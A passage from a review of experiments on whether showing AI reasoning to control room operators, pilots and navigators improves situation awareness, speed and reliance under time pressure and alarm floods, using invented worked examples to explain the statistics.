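A 2024 experiment also tested professionals and measured their awareness directly. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 navigators information from an autonomous system that steers ships clear of collisions and groundings. The job they had in mind resembles a control room operator's. Van de Merwe describes it in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* as supervising a ship from a remote control station and taking over when necessary.

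The navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, its planned actions, its reasoning and the input data it was using. The results were:

| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness overall | Improved | Got worse |
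| Level 2 awareness | Improved, and cancelled out the effect of complex traffic | No loss when the display was transparent |
| Mental workload | No increase | Got worse |
| Time to understand the system's decisions and plans | Longer when the display showed its reasoning | Longer |

The level 2 result is the most encouraging for explanations, because operators most need help in complicated situations. But the reported improvement was in comprehension of the agent's reasoning, which is awareness of the AI rather than of the task.

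Navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the screen also showed its reasoning, even though they reported no more workload. Asking operators only whether a display feels demanding would therefore miss the delay. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care with time-critical applications. An operator with eight minutes to respond has to read the reasoning and check the instruments in that time.

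The task was also a best case for transparency, because the navigators' job was to interpret the system's output and everything on the display was relevant to it. Control room operators, by contrast, read explanations while alarms come in and other equipment needs their attention.

### Pilots who had several things to do at once

A more recent experiment gave people that kind of competing work and got the opposite result. In the November 2025 report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators on a laboratory task with four simultaneous subtasks. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work.

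Each pilot completed four sessions, one for each combination of display (transparent or opaque) and handover to automation (voluntary or forced). Only the transparent display showed the automation's state and reasons. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, the freeze-and-question method, together with self-ratings and eye tracking.

The report gives effect sizes as η², which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that goes with a design choice:

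| Comparison | Result | η² |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent or opaque display, workload | Higher with the transparent display | 0.35 |
| Transparent or opaque display, awareness | Better comprehension and projection with the opaque display | 0.29 |
| Voluntary or forced handover, awareness | Better comprehension with the voluntary handover | 0.58 |

These effects are large, and comparing each pilot's results across sessions gave the sample of 24 more statistical power than separate groups would have. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

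The result doesn't transfer directly to a process plant. The automation was reacting to an estimate of the pilot's workload, so explaining its reasons would give the pilot little information about the state of the aircraft. It would be more like telling a reactor operator why the software has classed them as busy than why it predicts a trip. The pilots also had to divide their attention between the display and four subtasks, while the navigators had nothing else to look at.

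Both experiments therefore fit the idea that showing the automation's reasoning helps when the person needs to work on that reasoning and gets in the way otherwise. Neither experiment tested this idea, but giving navigators a second job would be an easy way to do so. Pilots also gained more from being able to choose when the automation took over than from any information about it on the display.

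### An AI decision aid in a simulated chemical plant

The experiment closest to real use of AI advice in a process control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Three papers report on it. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas et al., 2024) describes the decision aid and the main results. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2024) gives the wider design, with 92 participants in four groups. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu et al., 2024) adds eye-tracking data and correlations. The papers appear to share most of their data, so they count as one result rather than three.

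The main comparison involved 48 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All of them had prioritised alarms and full procedures on the screen, and 25 also had a box with the AI's suggestions. They dealt with three faults: a failed pressure control in the methanol tank, a failed nitrogen supply to the same tank, and a failed temperature control that could let the reactor overheat.

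#### How the aid works

The aid is built on an influence diagram. It begins by looking for readings that don't belong together, using a measure of conflict:

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the readings together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is the probability of seeing them together according to the model. A positive value means the combination is odd. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, but both happen together only 1% of the time. The conflict is then log(0.09/0.01), or about 2.2.

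The software then tries different faults to see whether one removes the conflict. If a control valve failure has a probability of 1%, and all three things occur together 0.8% of the time, the value becomes log(0.0009/0.008), or about −2.2. This removes the conflict, so the software reports a control valve failure as the cause.

Next it looks up to ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and compares the available actions by their expected value:

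EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here h runs over the possible outcomes and U is the value of each one, with accidents counted as losses. A tank explosion might count as a loss of $1 million, so a 2% chance of one would lower an action's total by $20,000. The aid recommends the action with the highest total.

The diagram gives a range for each setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour for the first fault. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, narrowed that to 5.6. The aid shows the exact figure only if it lies within the diagram's range, so the second model, which is less interpretable, cannot override the diagram.

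Participants saw the suspected fault, its possible consequences and a short list of actions, sometimes before any alarm had sounded. The display combined a causal explanation with a recommendation. The aid calculated a forecast, but participants could not use it to explore what would happen if they followed the advice. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding a "what if" display for this in future.

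#### Faster action

The table gives average times in seconds for 21 people in each group. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by their typical spread, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 or more is large.

| Fault | Measure | Without aid | With aid | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | First action | 276 | 107 | 1.7 | <0.01 |
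| Pressure control | Correct setting | 339 | 259 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | First action | 267 | 63 | 2.5 | <0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | Correct setting | 361 | 155 | 1.5 | <0.01 |
| Temperature control | First action | 190 | 117 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Temperature control | Correct setting | 788 | 680 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

For the first two faults, people with the aid started acting minutes earlier. The advantage was smaller and less certain for the temperature fault, which the control room could not fix on its own. Abbas and colleagues also found nearly the same consequences for the plant in both groups, so acting earlier did not clearly reduce bad outcomes.

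The evidence that the aid reduced workload is weaker. The overall score on the standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Of its six scales, only frustration was significantly lower with the aid (p = 0.04). Testing six independent scales at the 5% threshold gives about a 26% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Heart rate was also lower with the aid, but the difference was only borderline significant.

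#### Lower awareness scores, from different questions

The groups rated their own awareness similarly on SART. People with the aid scored significantly lower on SPAM, in which a researcher asks questions while the work continues. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these people relied too much on the aid, while those who worked through the full procedures took longer but learned more about the situation.

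That explanation is plausible, but the two groups did not get the same questions. The table shows the questions listed by Amazu and colleagues beside the results that Mietkiewicz and colleagues report for the same points in the scenario.

| When | Question without the aid | Question with the aid | Scores with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the alarm (level 1) | Which alarm should you verify first, and why? | What is the decision support system about? | Lower, p < 0.01 |
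| Planning what to do (level 2) | Why did the alarm go off, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? | Slightly lower, p = 0.14 |
| After acting (level 3) | What will change in the system now, and why? | The same question | Lower, p < 0.01 |

The level 1 difference is hard to interpret because choosing between two alarms tests different knowledge from describing a piece of software. A vague description of the software does not show whether the person had noticed the pressure. The level 2 questions also differ, and the level 2 scores did not differ reliably.

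The Level 3 result is the most worrying because everyone answered the same question. People who had followed the AI's advice were worse at saying what their own action would do to the plant. But this result also calls for caution, because researchers scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5 and anyone in the room could see which group a participant was in. They also mostly asked the questions at around 6, 8 and 12 minutes, by which time many people with the aid had acted and may have been thinking about something else.

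Abbas and colleagues refer to increased situational awareness in their abstract, but they report lower scores for the group with the aid in their results section and warn in their discussion that awareness may have fallen. Anyone who quotes this study in support of a product should say whether they are relying on the abstract's claim or the reported scores.

It is uncertain whether experienced operators would lose awareness in the same way. The students had trained on the formaldehyde plant for less than an hour and had little knowledge of their own to fall back on. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator to test whether more automation improves routine work but reduces awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails. They did not find this trade-off, and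 they considered the earlier evidence for it weak when applied to complex work.

#### Advice and explanation came together

The experiment can't show what the explanation did, because nobody received the advice without it. Separating the two takes four groups. For the reactor they would see:

| | No cause given | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| **No action advised** | The ordinary displays | "Coolant failure likely: flow is low and both thermometers agree" |
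| **Action advised** | "Cut the feed" | Both messages |

The formaldehyde experiment compared only the top left of this table with the bottom right. Suppose a plant ran all four groups, and operators answered 60% of the projection questions correctly with the ordinary displays, 45% with advice alone and 52% with both advice and an explanation. Comparing the ordinary displays with the complete aid would show only an 8-point drop in awareness, although the advice lowered it by 15 points and the explanation then raised it by 7. Removing the explanation to protect awareness would therefore lower it further.

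Some findings suggest this could happen. Eye tracking showed that people with the aid looked more at the suggestion than at the procedure. Skipping the troubleshooting steps saves time, but a person finds out what is wrong by doing them. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI as more explainable tended to have higher SPAM scores. This is only a correlation, and it isn't among those they describe as significant after correcting for the number of tests. It could equally mean that people who understood the plant found the suggestions easier to follow.

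In work on other human–agent tasks, Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, reports that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones, which give instructions. This would need to be tested in a process plant, where describing a fault could affect a trained operator and a newcomer quite differently.

### Why the reviews disagree

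Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments from safety-critical fields. They grouped the experiments by what the person had to do: respond to an agent's proposals, supervise agents, or only monitor. The overall trend favoured transparency. For people who responded to proposals or supervised, transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance without adding workload. The review did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored.

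Meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many studies, have reached different conclusions about transparency. Sargent and colleagues find benefits. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies that measured task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves it on average in comparable studies.

The findings disagree partly because they cover different outcomes. The 17-experiment review covered awareness, workload and performance, while the pooled result from ten studies was for performance alone. People can understand an agent better without performing better, especially if the agent was usually right and they would have accepted its proposals anyway.

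The review method also matters. Reviewers looking for a trend check whether most results point the same way. A meta-analysis estimates an average effect and its uncertainty, which grows when studies disagree. Suppose ten equally precise studies measure the effect of transparency on performance, and five find a large benefit of 0.8 while five find slight harm of −0.2. The average is 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.7. Because the interval includes zero, the meta-analysis doesn't show that transparency helps on average, even though it may help a great deal in half the settings.

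The lack of a clear average benefit therefore does not mean there is no benefit. An average is of limited use to someone specifying a display for one plant, who needs to know which of the ten settings that plant resembles. The displays also differed in what they showed, as in the SAT experiments, so there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

### Which awareness improves, and with which automation

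The best-supported benefit of seeing the AI's reasoning is better comprehension of what the automation is doing. The navigator experiment found this benefit even in heavy traffic, and the favourable review is consistent with it. The main exception is the aviators, who were doing four other things while reading about automation that responded to their own workload.

The evidence for level 3 is much weaker. In the formaldehyde plant, participants who were given a cause and a recommendation were worse at predicting the effects of their actions, and the aviators projected better without the transparent display. Neither experiment showed participants the two-line forecast described earlier, with and without the advised action. An explanation of the AI's reasoning may not be a substitute for that forecast.

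The benefit also depends on the automation:

| Kind of automation | Best available evidence | What a plant can reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|
| Local equipment automation, such as interlocks and protections | Two full-scope simulator studies with licensed nuclear crews | Better performance when the display shows what is active and why |
| A system that proposes or plans actions for a person to judge | 34 navigators; a review of 17 experiments | Better comprehension of the system, with more reading time |
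| A process decision aid that gives a cause and an action | 48 participants, mostly students | Faster action; possibly weaker projection |
| Automation that carries out procedures itself | One full-scope simulator study with licensed nuclear crews | No benefit established from separate displays |
| Automation that takes over tasks while the person does others | 24 Army aviators | Possibly more workload and less awareness |

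A plant with a limited budget would do well to start with the first row. Showing which interlock is holding a valve shut on the same screen as the valve needs no machine learning, and it is the only measure here with repeated support from licensed control room crews. An AI decision aid should be tested in a separate trial, where one group gets only the advice and everyone answers the same questions about the process.

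## Explanations under time pressure

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that navigators took longer to work out what a collision-avoidance system had decided when the screen also showed its reasoning. Those navigators had no alarms to answer, whereas a control room operator in a process upset may have less than a minute to take in the AI's advice and any explanation that comes with it.

### Where the time goes

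In an upset, the operator needs time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Then the process needs time to respond. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, show how to get some of these times from a plant's own logs, using the formaldehyde-plant experiment described in the previous section. For the failed pressure control, they timed three events from the start of the fault:

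- **Reaction time:** until the operator switches the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual
- **Response time:** until the operator's last adjustment to the valve
- **Recovery time:** until the low-pressure alarm clears

Reaction time includes the time operators take to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do, and the logs don't show how long each step takes. An early warning helps with the first step, while an explanation mainly affects the other two.

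When a supplier claims faster responses, it matters whether the claim refers to the first action or the correct setting. For this fault, operators with the AI aid took their first action 169 seconds sooner but reached the correct setting only 80 seconds sooner, about half the initial gain.

The reactor operator has eight minutes, or 480 seconds, between the AI's warning and the predicted trip. Suppose ten other alarms come in during that time and each takes 20 seconds to assess:

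| Use of time | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the process to respond | 180 |
| Carrying out the feed cut | 60 |
| Ten other alarms at 20 seconds each | 200 |
| Reading and judging the AI's advice and its explanation | 40 |
| **Total** | **480** |

The earlier forecast was based on a feed cut taking one minute to work. Allowing more time would be more cautious, and this time budget allows three minutes. If the cut works within a minute, the temperature peaks at 197 °C. If it takes three minutes, the reactor reaches 200 °C just as the cut takes effect, so there is no spare time for reading.

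The operator has 240 − 20n seconds for the AI's advice when there are n other alarms. That is four minutes with no other alarms, 40 seconds with ten and no time with twelve.

An operator reading at an ordinary speed of about four words a second can read 160 words in 40 seconds. But the operator also has to find the coolant flow and the second thermometer, which might take ten seconds each, and then think for five seconds before choosing. That leaves 15 seconds, or about 60 words, for the warning, the advice and the explanation together.

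Shortening the explanation is only one way to give the operator enough time. If the alarm system held back six of the ten alarms because they resulted from the same fault, the operator would gain 120 seconds. The operator would gain the same amount of time if a prediction came two minutes earlier, provided that it brought no additional alarms.

A small, reversible action can also give operators more time. Cutting the feed by a quarter within the first minute would reduce the reaction's heating from 4 to 3 °C a minute. Once the cut took effect a minute later, the temperature would rise by 0.5 °C a minute instead of 1.5, and the reactor would not reach 200 °C until about 20 minutes after the warning. If the thermometer turned out to be faulty, the plant would have lost a little production. This works only if the cooling gets no worse, and process engineers would have to approve the action in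 advance.

### Alarm floods

Some operators have faced far more than the reactor operator's ten alarms. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed several hours of upsets that began with an electrical storm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. At 20 seconds each, those alarms would have taken 92 minutes of work, but the operators had a combined 22 minutes.

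A valve at the refinery was shut while the control system showed it as open. The investigators also criticised the alarms, which were poorly prioritised, and the displays, which didn't help operators understand what was happening. An AI explanation based on the same valve signal would have repeated the error, and the operators would have had almost no time to read it.

Current guidance defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. The US standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, also give targets for normal operation. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and an average of about two is the most an operator can manage. Fewer than about 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms. Counting the AI's warning, the reactor operator gets eleven alarms in eight minutes, just over the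 flood threshold.

An operator who ignores the other ten alarms and goes straight to the AI's advice may miss one that shows which fault the reactor has, such as an alarm for a stopped coolant pump. A display that puts that alarm next to the AI's warning saves the operator from searching the list.

Amazu and colleagues' experiment supports dealing with the alarms first. They analysed data from 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups. The first group had ordinary alarms, the second had prioritised alarms, the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus the AI aid. Of the three faults, only the failed temperature control caused an alarm flood.

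During the alarm flood, fewer people in the group with prioritised alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than in the group with ordinary alarms (p = 0.034). The prioritised group also kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002), but the ordinary group matched the procedure's cooling setting more closely. Adding the AI aid made no significant difference to errors (p = 0.176), and it clearly improved speed only on the two simpler faults.

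This result does not prove that AI support fails in alarm floods. The groups had only 21 to 23 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The temperature fault also differed from the others in its repair as well as its alarms, since only a field operator could fix it. The comparison of ordinary and prioritised alarms involved 31 statistical tests, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Still, prioritised alarms are already standard good practice, and in this experiment they helped in the situation where the AI aid did not.

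Evidence from working operators is very limited. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, had three experienced press-line operators respond to four machine faults, once with warnings alone and once with causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Apak reports more stable trust and better awareness with the fuller display, but gives no figures for either. The operators worked under time pressure and could react badly to even a seemingly correct warning if it interrupted production. Because the study had only three participants and the fuller display added advice as well as explanations, it can only suggest questions for a larger trial.

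### Advice with 12 seconds to decide

Researchers at a University of Western Australia laboratory have tested whether transparency makes up for a short deadline. Participants manage uninhabited vehicles, meaning drones and their equivalents on land and water. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) describe the task in detail in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*.

For each mission, the participant chooses between two vehicles based on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. Each factor has a percentage weight, and conditions along the route, such as rain, change the figures. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant accepts it or chooses Plan B.

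With low transparency, the screen shows how the Recommender weighted the three factors. With high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor and a bar chart of the calculation behind each rating. When the Recommender gives wrong advice, it has either missed a condition or miscalculated a condition's effect, and the chart shows the omission or the wrong number. A careful participant can catch the mistake, just as a reactor operator could if the display showed that the AI had not used the second thermometer.

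Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate in accepting and rejecting the automation's advice and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy and raised trust and perceived usability, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

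These invented figures show what that pattern looks like:

| Correct decisions | 25 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 80% | 72% |
| High transparency | 86% | 78% |

Transparency adds 6 points at either deadline, and the shorter deadline lowers the result by 8 points at either level of transparency. If transparency had made up for the time pressure, the bottom right figure would be closer to 86%. A plant with results like these should keep the explanation, but it would gain more by giving operators another 13 seconds.

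Transparency in Tatasciore and Loft's study improved accuracy mainly by helping people accept right advice, and less by helping them reject wrong advice, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later experiment with the same task. Transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general.

Participants in this line of research are usually undergraduates, with 131 in the later 2024 experiment and 73 and 88 in the two that Tatasciore and colleagues published in 2025. They train for about an hour or less, then make 150 to 200 similar decisions in one sitting, with wrong advice in a fifth to a quarter of them. A control room operator, by contrast, has years of experience with one plant and may see a particular upset once in a career.

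The task is also easier than an upset because everything the participant needs is on one screen and no alarms interrupt. But the participant has to accept or reject the advice outright, while a reactor operator can cut the feed a little and look again. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to effects in a plant. The finding that people use good information less well when hurried probably applies to plants, because operators in an upset have more to do each second than these students had.

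### Letting people choose the level of detail

One compromise is to show little at first and let the operator ask for more. People who ask for details might also read them more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by comparing constant low transparency, constant high transparency, and letting operators choose the level for each mission.

In the first experiment, participants saw the conditions and weights for six seconds, rated the mission's difficulty and chose a level of detail, then had up to 24 seconds to decide. In the second, transparency was low by default, but participants could click for more at any time during the 30-second mission.

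Participants chose more detail on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, or 41% overall. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy over either fixed level of detail. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher when they could choose, perhaps because deciding whether to look took effort.

People rated the missions on which they asked for more detail as harder than the rest (5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9). But they did not ask significantly more often on high-risk missions (40%) than on low-risk ones (37%). In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for more detail and 12 asked every time.

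The lack of benefit is only limited evidence against letting people choose high transparency. In the first experiment, high transparency didn't improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong even when it was always on, so being able to choose it could hardly have helped. That result is unusual for this task, and an aggregated analysis of the laboratory's work to date still finds that fixed high transparency improves accuracy and saves time.

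The first experiment also shows how an explanation can raise the number of right decisions without improving anyone's judgement. Participants accepted 88% of the right advice with low transparency and 92% with high transparency, but they had also become more willing to accept advice of any kind. Signal detection theory separates the two effects:

d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

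c = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, d′ measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and a negative c means a tendency to agree. The average c went from −0.30 to −0.48. Calculated back from the averages, this change would be consistent with participants accepting roughly 33% of wrong advice, up from 28%. On those figures, d′ hardly changes (about 1.8 both times), so participants agreed more often but were about as good at telling right advice from wrong.

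A hurried operator saves time by agreeing with the AI more often. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) likewise reports that people checked the automation less and decided faster when it was more transparent. In the reactor, deciding faster with less checking helps if the coolant has failed but is dangerous if the thermometer is drifting.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

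Time pressure can also change which form of assistance works best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave online participants in the US logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. The AI's advice came with a short explanation, an intermediate step in the reasoning that participants could easily verify. Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, some saw them only after giving their own first answer, and some had no AI.

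The main experiment had 316 participants. Half of the conditions included a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, though nothing happened when it ran out. The AI chose the best medicine about 60% of the time. A correct but second-best medicine earned half a point. Over-reliance here means participants giving the AI's answer when a better one existed.

| Assistance | Score, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
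|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Without the timer, people did about equally well on all three measures with either form of advice. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster but accepted many more of the AI's poor answers. Their scores were about the same because they also accepted more of its good answers.

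Swaroop and colleagues therefore rate showing advice first as the better trade-off between accuracy and time when people are hurried. Whether this holds in a plant depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. If following bad advice wastes an hour's production, the time saved may justify the risk. If it could damage the reactor, an average score is the wrong basis for choosing advice first. The reactor operator would also find it hard to spare 14 seconds out of 40, so asking operators for their own answer first is better suited to slower problems.

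An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept working fast without one. A plant that trains operators only in rushed drills could teach them the same habit.

The puzzles were new to everyone, so participants had no expertise to draw on. Because the advice always came with its explanation, the experiment compares ways of timing advice and cannot show what the explanation contributed.

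### Pressure from the clock and from money

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the explanation given to 302 US crowdworkers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. One group got no explanation, one saw highlighted words (an attribution), and one read a reason written by ChatGPT.

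Each person worked under three kinds of pressure: a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, the same bonus with an $0.80 penalty for each wrong one, and a bonus paid only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

In both groups that had explanations, the time limit made people worse at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Written reasons had improved both without extra pressure, but the time limit cancelled that gain. The threat of losing money had mixed effects. People spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy barely changed.

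These patterns are suggestive at best, because in the statistical models the type of pressure predicted overall accuracy but neither measure of how people used the advice. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews, and participants had almost no way to check it, since people working alone do little better than chance on this task. ChatGPT wrote justifications for verdicts it was given instead of making the predictions itself, and it could have justified the opposite verdicts as easily.

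People given a 30-second limit took only about 20 seconds, compared with about 30 when there was no limit. They hurried more than they needed to, which made them less accurate. Telling the reactor operator how long they have could prevent a panicked decision, as suggested earlier, but a running countdown might cause one. A fixed clock time, such as "start feed cut by 14:04", may be less stressful. These experiments didn't test that alternative, so a plant should try both in its simulator.

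### What to show, and when

The operator doesn't need every part of an explanation during the upset. If the reactor warning comes at 14:00, the plant could divide the material like this:

| When | What the operator gets |
|---|---|
| At once | "Trip predicted 14:08. Start feed cut by 14:04. Coolant flow: low. Second thermometer: 188 °C." |
| On request | The forecast chart, other possible faults, contribution scores |
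| In training | Which instruments the AI uses, which faults it does not know, what it does when a sensor drifts |
| After the event | All inputs and outputs, the model version, what was on the screen and what the operator opened, with times |

The message in the top row takes about five seconds to read. Its last two items are plant readings, which give reasons for the advice and also let the operator check it. If the thermometer were drifting, the same line would show "Coolant flow: normal. Second thermometer: 180 °C", and the operator could see the conflict without opening another screen. Tatasciore and Loft found that transparency still helped when time was short, which supports keeping some reasons on the screen. The wording and choice of items are based on the time available and have not been tested with operators.

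There is less reason to make space for a confidence label. In the experiment with 131 undergraduates, half the participants also saw a label showing whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The label brought no overall benefit. When it was "somewhat", people rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and took longer to decide.

The second row should hold only information that an operator can safely do without. Almost a quarter of the students in the second adaptable-transparency experiment never asked for more detail, even though one click would have shown it immediately. Anything that might show the advice to be wrong therefore belongs in the first row. Keeping the rest in the second row is consistent with the aviator study.

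The evidence for training is indirect. In the first adaptable-transparency experiment, high transparency helped people accept correct advice only when they received it in the second half of the session, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may need steady practice to learn how to use it. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) concludes that the ability to use such information may depend on how well a person can keep their attention on what matters, which varies between people and has consequences for display design, selection and training. A plant should test its display on a range of operators, including ones who struggle with busy screens. Operators should practise both without time pressure and against realistic deadlines, given how long habits formed under time pressure lasted in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment.

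None of these studies tested what to keep for review, but a record is useful because the day after an upset, an engineer has hours to study contribution scores that the operator had no time to open. The record has to include what was on the screen at each moment, because an explanation generated afterwards, perhaps with an updated model, may differ from the one the operator saw.

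## Evidence that explanations can increase over-trust

An explanation can raise the number of correct decisions just by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right, as in one of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments with students. Several recent experiments, mostly in medicine, found that explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. In other experiments, explanations helped people reject wrong advice. Much of the difference between these results seems to depend on how easily people could check the explanation's claims.

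### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Suppose a plant gives its operators 100 recommendations, 85 right and 15 wrong, first without explanations and then with them. These are the invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70 of 85 | 80 of 85 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 9 = 79 | 80 + 5 = 85 |
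| Under-reliance | 18% | 6% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 67% |

A supplier could truthfully report that explanations raised correct decisions from 79 to 85, but over-reliance also rose, from 40% to 67%. By the signal detection measures from the previous section, d′ is about 1.2 without explanations and 1.1 with them, so the operators became no better at judging the advice. The criterion c moves from −0.3 to −1.0, which means they became much more willing to agree with it.

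Acceptance counts don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because an operator might have reached the same wrong conclusion alone. To find out, a tester asks for a first answer before showing the advice and a final answer afterwards. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, published in 2026, call it a positive consultation when right advice corrects a wrong first answer, and a negative consultation when wrong advice replaces a right one. Two common rates use the same idea:

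RAIR = wrong first answers corrected / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = right first answers kept / all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. A low RSR means that people often abandon correct answers because of the AI's advice.

In the invented plant, suppose operators' first answers were right in 10 of the 15 cases where the AI was wrong, and matched the AI's mistake in the other five. Without explanations, operators accepted wrong advice six times. Five of those were mistakes they had already made, so they kept nine of their 10 right answers, and RSR was 90%. With explanations, they kept only five, and RSR fell to 50%.

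Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, as it did in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle experiment. Tests that do this may therefore understate how much operators would over-rely on a control room screen that shows the advice immediately.

Both methods also miss errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes these from errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion. A test that only counts responses to advice can't record omissions, so some scenarios should include a fault that the AI misses.

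Over-reliance is slow to measure because wrong advice is rare. If the share of wrong advice that operators follow rises from 40% to 67%, a plant comparing separate groups of operators needs about 50 responses to wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. When only 15% of recommendations are wrong, that takes more than 300 recommendations per group, and more still because responses from the same operator resemble each other. Testers can add wrong advice to save time, but operators who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

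### How a better average can cost more

The 85 correct decisions look better than 79 only if all mistakes cost the same. Suppose rejecting right advice costs one unit and accepting wrong advice costs 20:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 15 × 1 = 15 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 × 20 = 120 | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| **Total cost** | **135** | **205** |

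The explanations prevented ten cheap mistakes and caused four expensive ones. They would break even if accepting wrong advice cost 2.5 times as much as rejecting right advice. In general, an explanation that makes people agree more reduces the total cost only if

P × g × (cost of rejecting right advice) > (1 − P) × h × (cost of accepting wrong advice)

where P is the share of advice that is right, g is the rise in acceptance of right advice, and h is the rise in acceptance of wrong advice.

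Whether it is more expensive to follow wrong advice or reject correct advice depends on what the advice is. A ratio of 20 to 1 might suit an AI that tells operators they can ignore an alarm or keep a damaged compressor running. With the reactor warning, however, an operator who cuts the feed on a false warning loses some production, while one who dismisses a real warning gets a trip. If the ratio is reversed, explanations reduce the cost in the same example from 306 to 110. The same style of explanation could therefore help with trip warnings but be harmful on messages that everything is fine.

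### Medical students and written reasons

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a randomised experiment with 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 prescription cases, each with five possible answers.

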